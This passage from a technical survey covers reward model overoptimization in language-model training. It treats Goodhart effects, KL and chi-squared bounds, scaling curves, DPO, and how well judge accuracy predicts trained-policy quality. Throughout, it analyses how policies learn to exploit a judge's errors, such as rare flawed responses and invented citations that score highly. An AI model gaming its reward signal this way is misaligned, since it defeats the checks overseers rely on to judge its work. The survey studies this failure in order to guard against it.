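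Adversarial Goodhart needs another agent with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of the cobra bounty in colonial India, where people supposedly bred cobras to collect the reward for dead ones. The calculation above doesn't require such an agent. The flaw spreads because it scores well, even if the policy has no representation of the judge. A policy that deliberately looked for the judge's weaknesses would be a worse problem, because the flaw's starting probability would no longer be fixed at one in 1,000. Gao and colleagues did not expect the versions of GPT-3 they used to be capable of this, and cautioned that their results might not hold for models that were.

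### What would make the errors harmless

Some errors have no effect on selection. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a constant added to every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

Errors that are unrelated to the judge's score are nearly as benign, because a high score then doesn't indicate a large error. A developer can arrange this for the ordinary responses in the example by multiplying every score by 0.8. The best-of-16 winner then scores 1.58 on average, which equals its expected quality. *Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat because one can just apply Bayes' rule and discount the score. But the discount doesn't change which response wins, and it doesn't help with the flaw, whose score only drops from 5 to 4. To discount the flaw properly, the developer would need to have examined responses that score around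 5, which the starting policy rarely writes.

A weaker condition is that errors are independent of quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that average quality then grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that extreme values of both error and quality are sufficiently rare and quality has no upper limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that optimization can become useless or harmful if extreme errors are more common. The rare flaw violates independence, because an error of +8 occurs only in responses with a quality of −3. Kwa and colleagues think that a dependence between error and quality also explains the decline Gao and colleagues observed.

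Optimization can fail even when the judge's errors average zero at every level of quality. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, the judge is exactly right about very good and very bad responses but makes large errors in both directions about mediocre ones (quality between −1 and 1). Almost all of the very highest scores then go to mediocre responses that the judge overrated. Kwa and colleagues say the average quality of these top scorers approaches zero as selection gets harder. Their numbers give 1, the top of the mediocre range, but in either case selecting harder no longer finds the best responses.

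A limit on the size of the judge's errors helps if it is small. If no error exceeds δ in either direction, the highest-scoring response can be at most 2δ worse than the best one available, because the judge can have overrated the former by at most δ and underrated the latter by at most δ. With δ = 0.1, the loss is at most 0.2, which is a useful guarantee. In the example, the flaw's error is 8, so the guarantee would allow a loss of at least 16, which is too large to be useful.

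Limiting a judge's scores doesn't prevent large errors, since a judge that scores from 0 to 9 can still give 9 to a response that deserves 0. But a cap can help by making flawed responses tie with ordinary ones they would otherwise outscore. Suppose the developer treats every score above 3 as a 3. About 3.6 ordinary responses in 1,000 now tie with the flawed ones, and these ordinary responses have an average quality of 2.67. Even with β close to zero, flawed responses make up only about 22 percent of the policy's responses, and average quality is about 1.45. This works because good responses that reach the cap outnumber flawed ones. Otherwise, flawed responses would still dominate. Kwa and colleagues add that a cap can itself be a mistake when extreme outcomes matter, as in a stock-trading system that must account for very large losses.

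Finally, the policy may be unable to produce the flaw. In the tilting formula, a response with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its score. But language models assign at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so in practice what matters is whether the flaw turns up during training. If one response in 1,000 has the flaw, one pass through the 117,000 prompts that Liu and colleagues used, with eight responses each, would produce about 940 flawed responses. If one in a million has it, the same pass would produce about one.

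Even a flaw that turns up in training spreads slowly at first, because each response influences training in proportion to its probability, as Shang and colleagues showed. A developer who stops early enough may never see it. But once its probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.1, the same score advantage pushes it up a hundred times harder.

Rarity gives less protection against the judge's mistakes when responses resemble one another. In Shang and colleagues' analysis, rewarding one response also raises the probability of others with similar features. For example, a policy might at first make slightly overconfident claims often but never invent citations. If the judge rewards the overconfident claims, training can make invented citations more likely before the policy has produced any. Once they appear, the judge can reward them directly.

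## How far a policy can move before quality falls

A developer usually can't see a judge's rare mistakes in advance, but can measure how far training has moved the policy. The faster the judge's errors grow with that distance, the sooner its measured agreement with humans stops being informative. Researchers have studied this relationship by plotting curves and proving bounds.

### The 2022 curves

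Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements, mostly with policies of 1.2 billion parameters. They plotted the reference evaluator's score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fit the curves, where R is the gain in reference score:

- Best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a sets how steeply quality climbs, and b sets how strongly the curve bends downwards. (The second formula breaks down very close to zero, where its slope would be infinite.)

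The normal model from the previous section explains why d is the square root of the KL divergence. Without the flaw, tilting with penalty β raises the judge's average score by 1.25/β, at a KL divergence of 1.25/(2β²). The gain is therefore √2 × d standard deviations, which is linear in d. Quality also rises linearly with d, but more slowly. The model predicts no curvature, so b measures the effects it leaves out, which Gao and colleagues think are mainly extremal Goodhart.

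The formulas also give the point at which overshooting erases the whole gain in quality. Under best-of-n, quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to about best-of-150. Under reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

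Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then used it to correctly predict results up to n = 60,000, where the KL divergence is about 10.

Larger judges allowed more optimization. Both constants changed smoothly with the judge's size, except that under reinforcement learning a single value of a fit every judge, so only b improved. Even a modest reduction in b moves the peak much further out, because the peak's position depends exponentially on b. With a/b = 2, the peak comes at a KL divergence of 7.4, and cutting b by a fifth moves it to about 20.

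More training data for the judge also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, judges of every size did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues suspected that two judges with the same loss on held-out comparisons would hold up equally well under optimization, whatever mix of size and data had produced that loss, and they found weak evidence for this. If they're right, held-out loss helps predict how far a policy can move before quality falls, at least among judges of one family trained on one evaluator's labels.

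The policy's size mattered less than the researchers expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than a smaller one, since it started out better, but the quality of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The researchers tried only these two sizes.

A developer could look up a safe KL divergence only for a particular optimization method, because reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same quality, and also diverged further before quality began to fall. Its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas that of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n. Some changes to a policy, such as a new habit of phrasing that the judge ignores, increase the divergence without affecting the judge score or the reference score. Others add little divergence but change the scores substantially. When Gao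 and colleagues plotted reference score against judge score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak reference score.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. The reference score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whether or not the run used a penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping early. At a given distance, it raised the judge's score but not the reference score, which widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

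Collecting new labels and retraining the judge during optimization should help more. If a developer splits the distance d into k equal stages, each with a new judge, the formula predicts an extra gain of b × d × log k. This assumes that a and b stay the same across stages and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction.

### Training without a separate judge

Some methods, the best known being direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the judge and train the policy directly on human comparisons. DPO uses a rearranged form of the tilting formula from the previous section, in which a response's score equals β × log(new probability/old probability), plus a constant for each prompt. A policy therefore implies a judge, and DPO adjusts the policy until the implied judge agrees with the raters.

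Quality can also fall when a policy is trained without a separate judge. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven penalty strengths and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with ones written by people. As the KL divergence grew, the models' win rate rose and then fell. With weak penalties, the models often did best after seeing a quarter of the data and got worse over the rest of a single pass.

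The reinforcement learning formula from 2022 fit these curves well, with the win rate in place of the reference score. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fit about equally well, so the result is stronger evidence for the square root than for the logarithm. The smallest model moved furthest and declined soonest. IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected responses, declined least.

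Rafailov and colleagues also checked how often each model's implied judge agreed with the recorded preferences. Among models of the same size, this agreement had no discernible relationship with summary quality.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and raters compare the first two twice, preferring each once. The best fit gives these two equal scores. A policy that writes each half the time achieves this, but so does one that almost always writes the third response, which the raters never compared, and writes the other two equally rarely. Comparisons constrain only the relative probabilities of the responses in them. Real data cover a tiny share of possible responses, so training can move a lot of probability to the rest while agreement stays the same.

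### How the amount of data limits the distance

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how a and b depend on the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one. If human raters or a reference evaluator supply M comparisons, and the policy may move by a KL divergence of at most K, the theorem says that

average gain in true quality ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

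where σ is the standard deviation of true quality and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

This formula combines two ceilings. The first, σ√(2K), is the straight line from the normal model, and even a perfect judge can't exceed it. The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The best of that many normal draws is, on average, no more than σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean, and the comparisons give no information about any other response. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving the policy further can't raise the ceiling.

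The safe distance therefore grows very slowly with data. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the useful limit on K by about 2.3, and going from 600 to 300,000 raises it by about 6.2.

The proof assumes that the qualities of different responses are independent and normally distributed, that nobody used knowledge of quality or of the eventual prompt to choose the comparisons, and that the starting policy doesn't favour good responses. Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions, because a real judge generalizes from one response to similar ones. The theorem also predicts that quality levels off rather than falls. Its judge scores each response at its expected quality given the data, and optimizing harder against such a judge never lowers average quality. Quality falls only if the judge gives confident but wrong scores to responses it has little data on.

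The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference evaluator and trained judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its preferences. For each judge, the researchers drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the n at which best-of-n gave the highest reference score. For the smallest judge, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in this peak and one based on log M explained 99.0 percent, a difference too small to favor either. Curves based on √M and M explained 80 and 57 percent. With the two larger judges and noise-free labels, √(log M) fit significantly better than log M.

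In either version, the returns from labelling diminish sharply. But the experiment didn't use human raters or train a policy. It only selected or reweighted responses that the starting policy wrote, so it leaves out responses that a policy would learn to write in training but the starting policy would rarely produce.

### What a correlation can guarantee

The theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues connects the validation check to the distance directly. Its proof takes only a few lines.

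Rescale the judge's score J and the true quality U so that both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the starting policy's responses, and let r be their correlation there. J then splits into a part that follows quality and a part that doesn't:

J = r × U + √(1 − r²) × E,

where E also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and is uncorrelated with U.

Let w be a response's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the starting policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of (w − 1)² over the starting policy's responses. It also equals the average of w over the trained policy's responses, minus 1. A χ² of 4 means the trained policy's responses are, on average, five times as likely as they were under the starting policy.

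Training changes the average of any quantity by the starting policy's average of (w − 1) times that quantity. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of E can therefore rise by at most √χ². Putting this into the equation for J gives

true gain ≥ (judge gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

The judge in the previous section had r = 0.894 before the rare flaw, so 1 − r² = 0.2, and it agreed with true quality on about 85 percent of pairs. Suppose training raises the judge's average score by 0.8 standard deviations at χ² = 4. The amount to subtract is √(0.2 × 4) = 0.894, so the bound is (0.8 − 0.894)/0.894, or about −0.11. The policy may have improved, but the theorem can't rule out that it got slightly worse.

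*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* gives a sharper version, which finds the worst true reward consistent with the correlation:

true gain ≥ r × judge gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − judge gain²).

It gives −0.10 in the example. Both bounds reach zero where the judge gain equals √((1 − r²) × χ²), so the sharper one doesn't extend the safe range.

At a given χ², the judge's score can rise by at most √χ², or 2 in the example. With r = 0.894, the theorem guarantees some improvement in quality only if the policy has achieved at least 45 percent of that maximum. A policy that has moved a long way for a small gain in score has probably changed in many ways that the score doesn't reward, and the bound has to allow for the worst effect those changes could have on quality.

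Best-of-n raises the judge's score efficiently for the distance it moves the policy, so the guarantee lasts longer. If scores are normally distributed, best-of-16 has a χ² divergence of 7.3 and raises the judge's score by 1.77 standard deviations, which guarantees a true gain of about 0.63. The guaranteed gain falls to zero at around best-of-50. For the judge with the rare flaw, this happens slightly earlier, before average quality peaks at about best-of-65.

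The theorem assumes that the developer knows r over all of the starting policy's responses. A validation sample provides only an estimate, and if its responses came from other models, it may not estimate r for the starting policy. The theorem also requires every response the trained policy can produce to have had a nonzero probability under the starting policy. Language models nearly always meet this condition, but χ² can still become very large if training makes a previously very unlikely response more likely.

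### Why the choice of divergence matters

Developers usually penalize KL divergence, for which Laidlaw and colleagues have no comparable theorem. χ² is stricter about rare responses because it uses w itself, while KL divergence uses the logarithm of w. The table assumes that training makes one kind of response more common and leaves the proportions among the others unchanged.

| Share before training | Share at χ² = 4 | Share at KL = 1 |
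|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 69% |
| 1% | 21% | 36% |
| 0.1% | 6.4% | 22% |
| 0.01% | 2.0% | 16% |

The two limits are about equally strict for a common response, but for one that starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the KL limit allows eight times as much as the other. A limit on KL divergence therefore protects least against the responses that a validation sample is most likely to miss.

The choice between a KL and a χ² penalty made less difference in practice than the theory might suggest. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a chat model against a small reward model and used a larger one as the reference evaluator. The starting policy scored 16.37 with the reference. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and training with a χ² penalty raised it to 16.94. These are medians over five runs at each method's best penalty strength,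 which a developer couldn't have identified without a reference evaluator. Results varied less between runs with χ², but the difference between the two penalties' medians is smaller than the spread of the KL runs.

Both penalties become harder to apply when the policy acts over many steps. In one simulation by Laidlaw and colleagues, a policy gives insulin to patients with diabetes, and the judge also rewards saving money on insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the distribution of any single action, but over time it takes blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Penalties on individual actions did not improve on the starting policy, while penalties on the situations the policy reached did. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on individual actions can guarantee an improvement. The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that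 writes one response, but they differ for an agent that acts over many steps.

### Coverage

A policy may have to move a long way because good responses are rare at the start. To account for this, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares the policy a developer ends up with to one that writes good responses, and analyses how far short it will fall. Coverage is calculated by dividing the probability of a response under the comparison policy by its probability under the starting policy, then averaging this ratio over the comparison policy's responses. The average equals χ² + 1, and a high value means the starting policy covers good responses poorly.

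They measure the judge's error as the mean squared error, ε², over the starting policy's responses. They prove that for any method of choosing a response, there is some judge with this error and some true reward for which the shortfall is at least a quarter of √(coverage × ε²). With coverage of 16 and a typical error (ε) of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, that minimum shortfall is 0.1, however many responses are sampled.

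Best-of-n can do worse than this minimum. Apart from constant factors and a logarithm, its shortfall is at most

coverage/n + √n × ε.

The first term is the risk of not drawing a good response, which shrinks as n grows. The second is the risk of being misled by the judge's errors. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely, so the average squared error among winners is at most n × ε², and their average error is at most √n × ε. With coverage of 10 and ε = 0.01, the two terms add up to about 1.03 at n = 10, 0.19 at n = 160 and 1 at n = 10,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, quality can't fall short by more than 1 anyway, so only the bound at n = 160 is informative.

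Huang and colleagues prove that for some judges the shortfall grows like √n × ε. For most it's probably far smaller. In the normal model, ε was 0.5 and the average error among best-of-1,000 winners was 0.72, whereas √1,000 × 0.5 is almost 16. The theorem gives a larger figure because it also covers judges whose entire error comes from overrating a few rare responses.

They also propose a method that sets a threshold and picks responses with a probability proportional to how far their score exceeds it. This approximates the best policy under a χ² penalty. The method's guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. It matches the minimum shortfall up to constant factors if the developer sets the penalty correctly, which requires knowing both the coverage and the judge's error. Citing earlier work, they note that the corresponding method with a KL penalty can fail to reach this guarantee whatever the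 penalty's strength. On grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while under the new method it rose and levelled off.

### Extreme scores

In theory, the KL penalty can fail more drastically. Kwa and colleagues show that if very high scores are common enough, a policy can raise the judge's average score without limit while hardly moving from its starting point.

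The condition is a heavy tail, meaning the chance of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose this chance is 1/t³ under the original policy. A new policy that scores above 1,000 one time in 1,000 raises the judge's average by at least about 1. Such responses were a million times rarer under the original policy, but the KL divergence is only about 0.001 × log(1,000,000), or 0.014. A policy that scores above a million one time in a million achieves the same gain with a divergence below 0.00003. If the extreme scores are errors, true quality barely changes, because the new policy behaves like the original almost all the time.

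With a normal distribution, the same strategy requires a larger KL divergence as t grows. The chance of a score above t falls roughly as e^(−t²/2), so writing such responses one time in t requires a KL divergence of about t/2. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any judge with light-tailed scores, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in score.

They then looked at two real reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts generated by a chat model looked approximately normal. The smaller model's scores on random strings of tokens did too, but Starling's scores on such strings were harder to classify. A search for inputs that Starling overrated found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text. But the chat model was so unlikely to write this input that a policy producing it 1 percent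 of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 from the chat model, and its average score would rise by about 0.02.

So these two models were probably not at risk of the drastic failure. But light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors, and a better search might find worse inputs. A judge that scores from 0 to 9 can't produce heavy-tailed scores. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has. The penalty gives no protection when errors are heavy-tailed, and quality can still fall when they are light-tailed, as in the rare-flaw example.

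### Reading a small KL divergence

*Better Call Reward* (2026), a report on a legal reasoning model, appears to show accuracy falling quickly even though the policy had moved very little. The logged KL divergence was about 0.001 after 15 training steps, 0.002 after 30 and 0.007 after 45. Over these steps the reward rose, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 44 to 33 percent. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions was 43 percentage points below the original model's.

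The early KL divergence of 0.007 is too small to explain the whole measured fall in accuracy if it covers whole responses. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of K changes the probability of any event by at most √(K/2), so accuracy could differ from the starting policy's by only about 6 points. Training software often logs the average per token, which would add up to 2 or more over a response of several hundred tokens. Chance may also explain part of the fall, since the test had only 84 questions. A developer can't treat a small logged KL as a sign of safety without knowing what it averages over.

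Even a correctly measured distance does not show whether a policy has moved toward correct answers or toward errors the judge accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) considers a fixed judge that accepts or rejects each response and never rejects a correct one. Suppose it accepts two kinds of answer, only one of which is correct. Its verdicts, the training record and the KL divergence would be the same whichever kind was correct. Making the first kind rarer without reducing the second would therefore help if the first kind were wrong, but do harm if it were correct. The paper proves that no method relying only on the policy and the judge's verdicts, including a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers.

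This doesn't contradict the correlation bound, because the correlation is itself information about correctness from outside the training run. It is measured once, during the validation check, and nothing in the training record updates it.

Moya and colleagues also work out when quality falls as reward rises. Suppose the judge accepts 60 percent of responses and 10 percent of those are wrong, so 54 percent of all responses are correct. If acceptance rises to 70 percent but a quarter of accepted responses are now wrong, only 52.5 percent are correct. Correctness falls whenever the growing share of errors outweighs the gain from higher acceptance. They treat training as a smooth path without noise. On that path, accepted errors, like the rare flaw, tend to spread faster as they become more common.

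### Other patterns

Quality doesn't always rise and then fall. In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) compared successive checkpoints, or saved copies of a policy, from several small training runs. The policies were about the size of GPT-2, and most runs used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm Gao and colleagues also used. Between each checkpoint and the next, Abahana recorded whether the reward model's score rose or fell and whether a Claude model's helpfulness rating moved in the same direction.

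Of 31 such steps, both scores rose in 7. Only the reward rose in 4, which is the pattern of reward hacking. Both scores fell in 5, and only the helpfulness rating rose in 6. The other 9 fit none of these patterns. Scores from a second judge, from OpenAI, moved in the opposite direction to the first judge's in 14 of the 31 steps.

Averages also hid changes on individual prompts. Abahana matched responses to the same prompt across checkpoints and found the hacking pattern in 127 of 1,920 comparisons. In 3 of 12 training settings, it appeared on some prompts but never in the averages. It was most common in an aggressive run with no KL penalty, where it appeared in 14.5 percent of comparisons. A stronger penalty didn't reliably make it rarer, since the share was under 1 percent at penalties of 0.005 and 0.01 but over 9 percent at 0.03.

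Many of these changes may be noise. In the 448 comparisons where both scores clearly moved, the four combinations of up and down were almost equally common. If the two scores had moved independently, the hacking pattern would have appeared about 115 times, close to the 127 observed. When Abahana ignored changes smaller than 0.2 points, the pattern disappeared from the checkpoint averages, but 86 of the 127 cases on individual prompts remained. The study used only 64 prompts and did not repeat its training runs. Its results don't establish how often each pattern occurs in larger models, but they do show that a single pair of checkpoints is weak evidence about where a policy is on the curve.

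## How well agreement predicts the trained policy

Training a policy to test a judge takes far more resources than checking the judge on a validation sample, so developers would like to choose between judges based on their agreement with humans. Several groups of researchers have tested whether this works by measuring the agreement of several judges offline, optimizing a policy against each one, and comparing the results. Judges with higher agreement usually produced better policies, but the reported correlations range from 0.87 to below zero.

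### Ninety judge and reference pairs

The ten reward models that Wen and colleagues trained with different shares of reversed labels form 90 pairs of a judge and a reference evaluator. The researchers optimized a policy against each model with identical settings, then calculated for each pair

(gain in reference score from optimizing against the judge) / (gain in reference score from optimizing against the reference itself).

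If the reference score starts at 2, reaches 6 when the policy trains on the reference and reaches 5 when it trains on the judge, the ratio is (5 − 2)/(6 − 2), or 3/4. The ratio is negative if training on the judge leaves the policy worse than it started. Wen and colleagues use this ratio to estimate regret, the quality a developer loses by optimizing against the judge instead of the truth.

They measured agreement on RewardBench, a widely used collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. The Spearman rank correlation between agreement and the ratio, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.75 for best-of-1,280 and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. They also report Kendall's tau, which implies that the more accurate of two judges gave the better result about 83 percent of the time under best-of-n and 73 percent under PPO. Chance would give 50 percent,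 so agreement is clearly informative.

But judges with almost the same accuracy often produced policies of very different quality. With PPO, a KL penalty of 0.05 raised the correlation between judge accuracy and policy quality from 0.48 to 0.67, perhaps because it kept the policy closer to its starting point. Without a penalty, however, the main experiment gave a correlation of 0.61 and a second set of results gave the 0.48, so differences of about 0.1 between such correlations may be noise.

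Wen and colleagues also tested which pairs of responses were most predictive. They ranked many responses to each prompt by reference score and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. The most predictive pairs for best-of-n contained a middling response and a poor one, while those for PPO contained a top response and a middling one. This is probably because PPO moves the policy further, so the policy soon writes mostly responses that would have ranked near the top at the start, and the judge has to tell those apart.

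Using responses from the policy's own starting model raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n.

Collecting five responses per prompt instead of two gives ten pairs to compare instead of one. This raised the correlation slightly, from about 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and 0.67 for PPO. For a fixed total number of responses, more responses per prompt generally worked better than more prompts. This advantage mostly disappears once the cost of labelling is included, because raters need many comparisons to rank five responses. For a fixed number of comparisons, extra responses helped best-of-n at first and made no significant difference to PPO.

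This experiment probably overstates how well agreement predicts the trained policy, because the judges differed mainly in how much random noise their training labels contained, and accuracy measures that kind of difference well. In another test, Wen and colleagues trained judges on different amounts of data instead. Accuracy predicted best-of-n results much less well for these judges than for judges of different sizes trained on the same data.

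### Good at selecting, poor at training

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) tested judges that developers might use. Its 1,865 prompts cover areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety, and most are previously unpublished questions from real users. On most prompts, the judge has to score one good response above three bad ones, so a random guess is right 25 percent of the time. The benchmark mainly measures agreement with correctness labels rather than with raters' tastes.

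The best evidence that agreement predicts results comes from a best-of-16 experiment. Researchers generated 16 responses to each question with Tulu 3 8B SFT, an instruction-following model from the Allen Institute for AI, and had 113 judges choose among them. Across seven tests of skills such as mathematics, programming and factual recall, the judges' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose. The researchers deliberately used a fairly weak model because stronger models got more of the 16 responses right, which left the judges fewer wrong ones to reject. The benchmark may therefore be less informative for a strong policy.

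They then trained the same model with PPO against 17 judges. Before training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The two result columns in the table use different sets of tests, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

| Judges | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage and prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
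| Same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same lineage, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Here, a judge has the same lineage as the policy if both were built from the same series of post-trained models. The judges in the last row were built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model as Tulu but different post-training.

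In the first row, benchmark scores differ by almost 19 points, but PPO results differ by only 1.2. The best policy came from a judge that scored 55.6. In the last row, the judge with the highest benchmark score was also the best at choosing among 16 responses, yet training against it raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points, compared with 2.3 points for a deliberately poor judge that scored 42.0.

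A weaker KL penalty did not close the gap between lineages, and the cause of the gap is unclear. Malik and colleagues found that judges slightly favour text from their own lineage, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama judges ranked Tulu's responses very well before training. The problem may arise only once training changes the policy's responses.

Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for successful training. The mismatched judges support the claim that it is not sufficient. The claim that it is necessary rests on just three poor judges, two of which did worse than chance on the benchmark. Razin and colleagues also proved that an inaccurate judge can in principle improve a policy quickly. A more cautious reading is that a very low score is a good reason to reject a judge, and that above some level further gains in score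 matter little.

The PPO results also omit any later decline. For each judge, Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint they found across several training settings, so a policy that improved and then collapsed is scored at its peak. Judges that look equally good in the first row could differ a lot in how long they remain safe to train against.

### Votes from real users

Benchmarks with known answers leave out much of what people care about in a response. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore asked people to compare the trained policies. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine judges each scored all of them. For each judge, the researchers paired the top-scoring response to each prompt, as the preferred one, with a random other response, as the rejected one. They then trained a copy of the model on these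 pairs with DPO. They put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the responses of two anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes.

The best predictor of a policy's rating was its judge's accuracy on a separate set of 16,038 user votes, and Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 77 percent for their evaluation. They also checked whether each judge ranked 20 well-known chatbots in the same order as users did, but agreement on this ranking had almost no relationship with the trained policy's rating. A judge can get such a ranking right by averaging over thousands of responses, but in training it must choose between individual responses to the same prompt. For these nine judges, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings.

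With only nine cases, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.95, by the usual approximation. Frick and colleagues also compared seven measures across seven categories of prompt, and the highest of so many uncertain estimates is probably too high, for the same reason that the winner in best-of-n selection is usually overrated.

Frick and colleagues also summarized each judge by its weaker categories instead of its average. The correlation for accuracy then peaked at 0.80, and nearly every other measure improved too. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area in which its judge is weak. With nine judges, the rise from 0.77 to 0.80 is too small to prove this, and at least one judge fits the explanation poorly. InternLM2-7B-Reward picked the working program over the faulty one in only 44 percent of programming pairs, yet its policy got the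 third-highest rating of the nine.

The original model, with no extra training, had a rating of 1178. Five of the trained policies were rated higher, from 1189 to 1216. The other four scored between 1172 and 1176, which is within the margin of error of the original, so training against nearly half of the judges did not measurably improve users' ratings. The researchers had picked these judges because they were popular and did well on RewardBench. Even the best policy led the original by only 38 points, which means users would prefer it about 55 percent of the time.

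### When a less accurate judge does better

Two studies report that training with a more accurate judge can give worse results. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, trained small T5 language models to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. They saved judges at many stages of the judges' training, with accuracies of 64 to 77 percent for factuality, 49 to 69 percent for relevance and 44 to 70 percent for completeness. For all three qualities and three policy sizes, the best policy came from a moderately accurate judge.

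Chen and colleagues think that very accurate judges lead to overfitting, while moderately accurate ones give rewards better suited to the task. The relevance result also fits the argument about reward variance, since the judge that trained the best policy gave more varied rewards than the most accurate judge. But for factuality, the judge that trained the best policy gave less varied rewards, so variance can't explain all three results.

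Chance may explain much of the paradox. The reference evaluators were reward models with accuracies of 70 to 78 percent, barely better than the best judges, so the measurements of quality were noisy. If every judge above some level of accuracy trains about equally good policies, the top result will probably come from the middle of the range because more judges are there. The results of Malik and colleagues fit this explanation. The judge with the best PPO result had only the eighth-highest benchmark score of the nine in its group, but its lead of 0.3 points is too small to show that lower accuracy helped.

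In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a more specific way that a judge's accuracy can fail to predict its value for training. They tested two judges and, for each one, changed only how it reported its verdicts, either marking each rubric criterion as met or not met or rating it from 0 to 10. They used these verdicts to train two small policies with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, and had a stronger model grade the results.

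The ratings gave better policies in 10 of 16 comparisons, which could easily happen by chance. With the stronger judge, gpt-oss-20b, they won 7 of 8, although its ratings were less accurate than its met/not met verdicts in all four settings tested. (The two accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable. A rating of 7 where the reference gives 8 counts as 90 percent right, while a met/not met verdict is simply right or wrong.)

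Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage of ratings to fewer ties. With five equally weighted criteria, met/not met verdicts allow only six different rewards, while ratings allow 51. A group in which all eight responses get the same reward provides no learning signal for GRPO. Ratings produced fewer tied pairs in every setting and fewer completely tied groups in seven of eight.

Ties can't fully explain how well the trained policy performs either. When gpt-oss-20b gave met/not met verdicts without writing a critique, 39 percent of one policy's groups of medical answers were completely tied, compared with 6 percent when it wrote a critique first. But that policy's test scores were no worse.

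Other design choices affected accuracy and training value in the same direction. Asking the judge about all the criteria in one call made it less accurate in 7 of 8 settings, and the resulting policies were better in only 6 of 16 comparisons. Having the judge give its verdict before its critique generally improved both accuracy and training. The study therefore shows that a change in format can alter something else that training depends on, but not that accuracy is irrelevant.

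### Why the correlations differ

The 2026 survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* still describes the relationship between a judge's accuracy and the trained policy as poorly understood. But several differences between the studies explain much of their disagreement.

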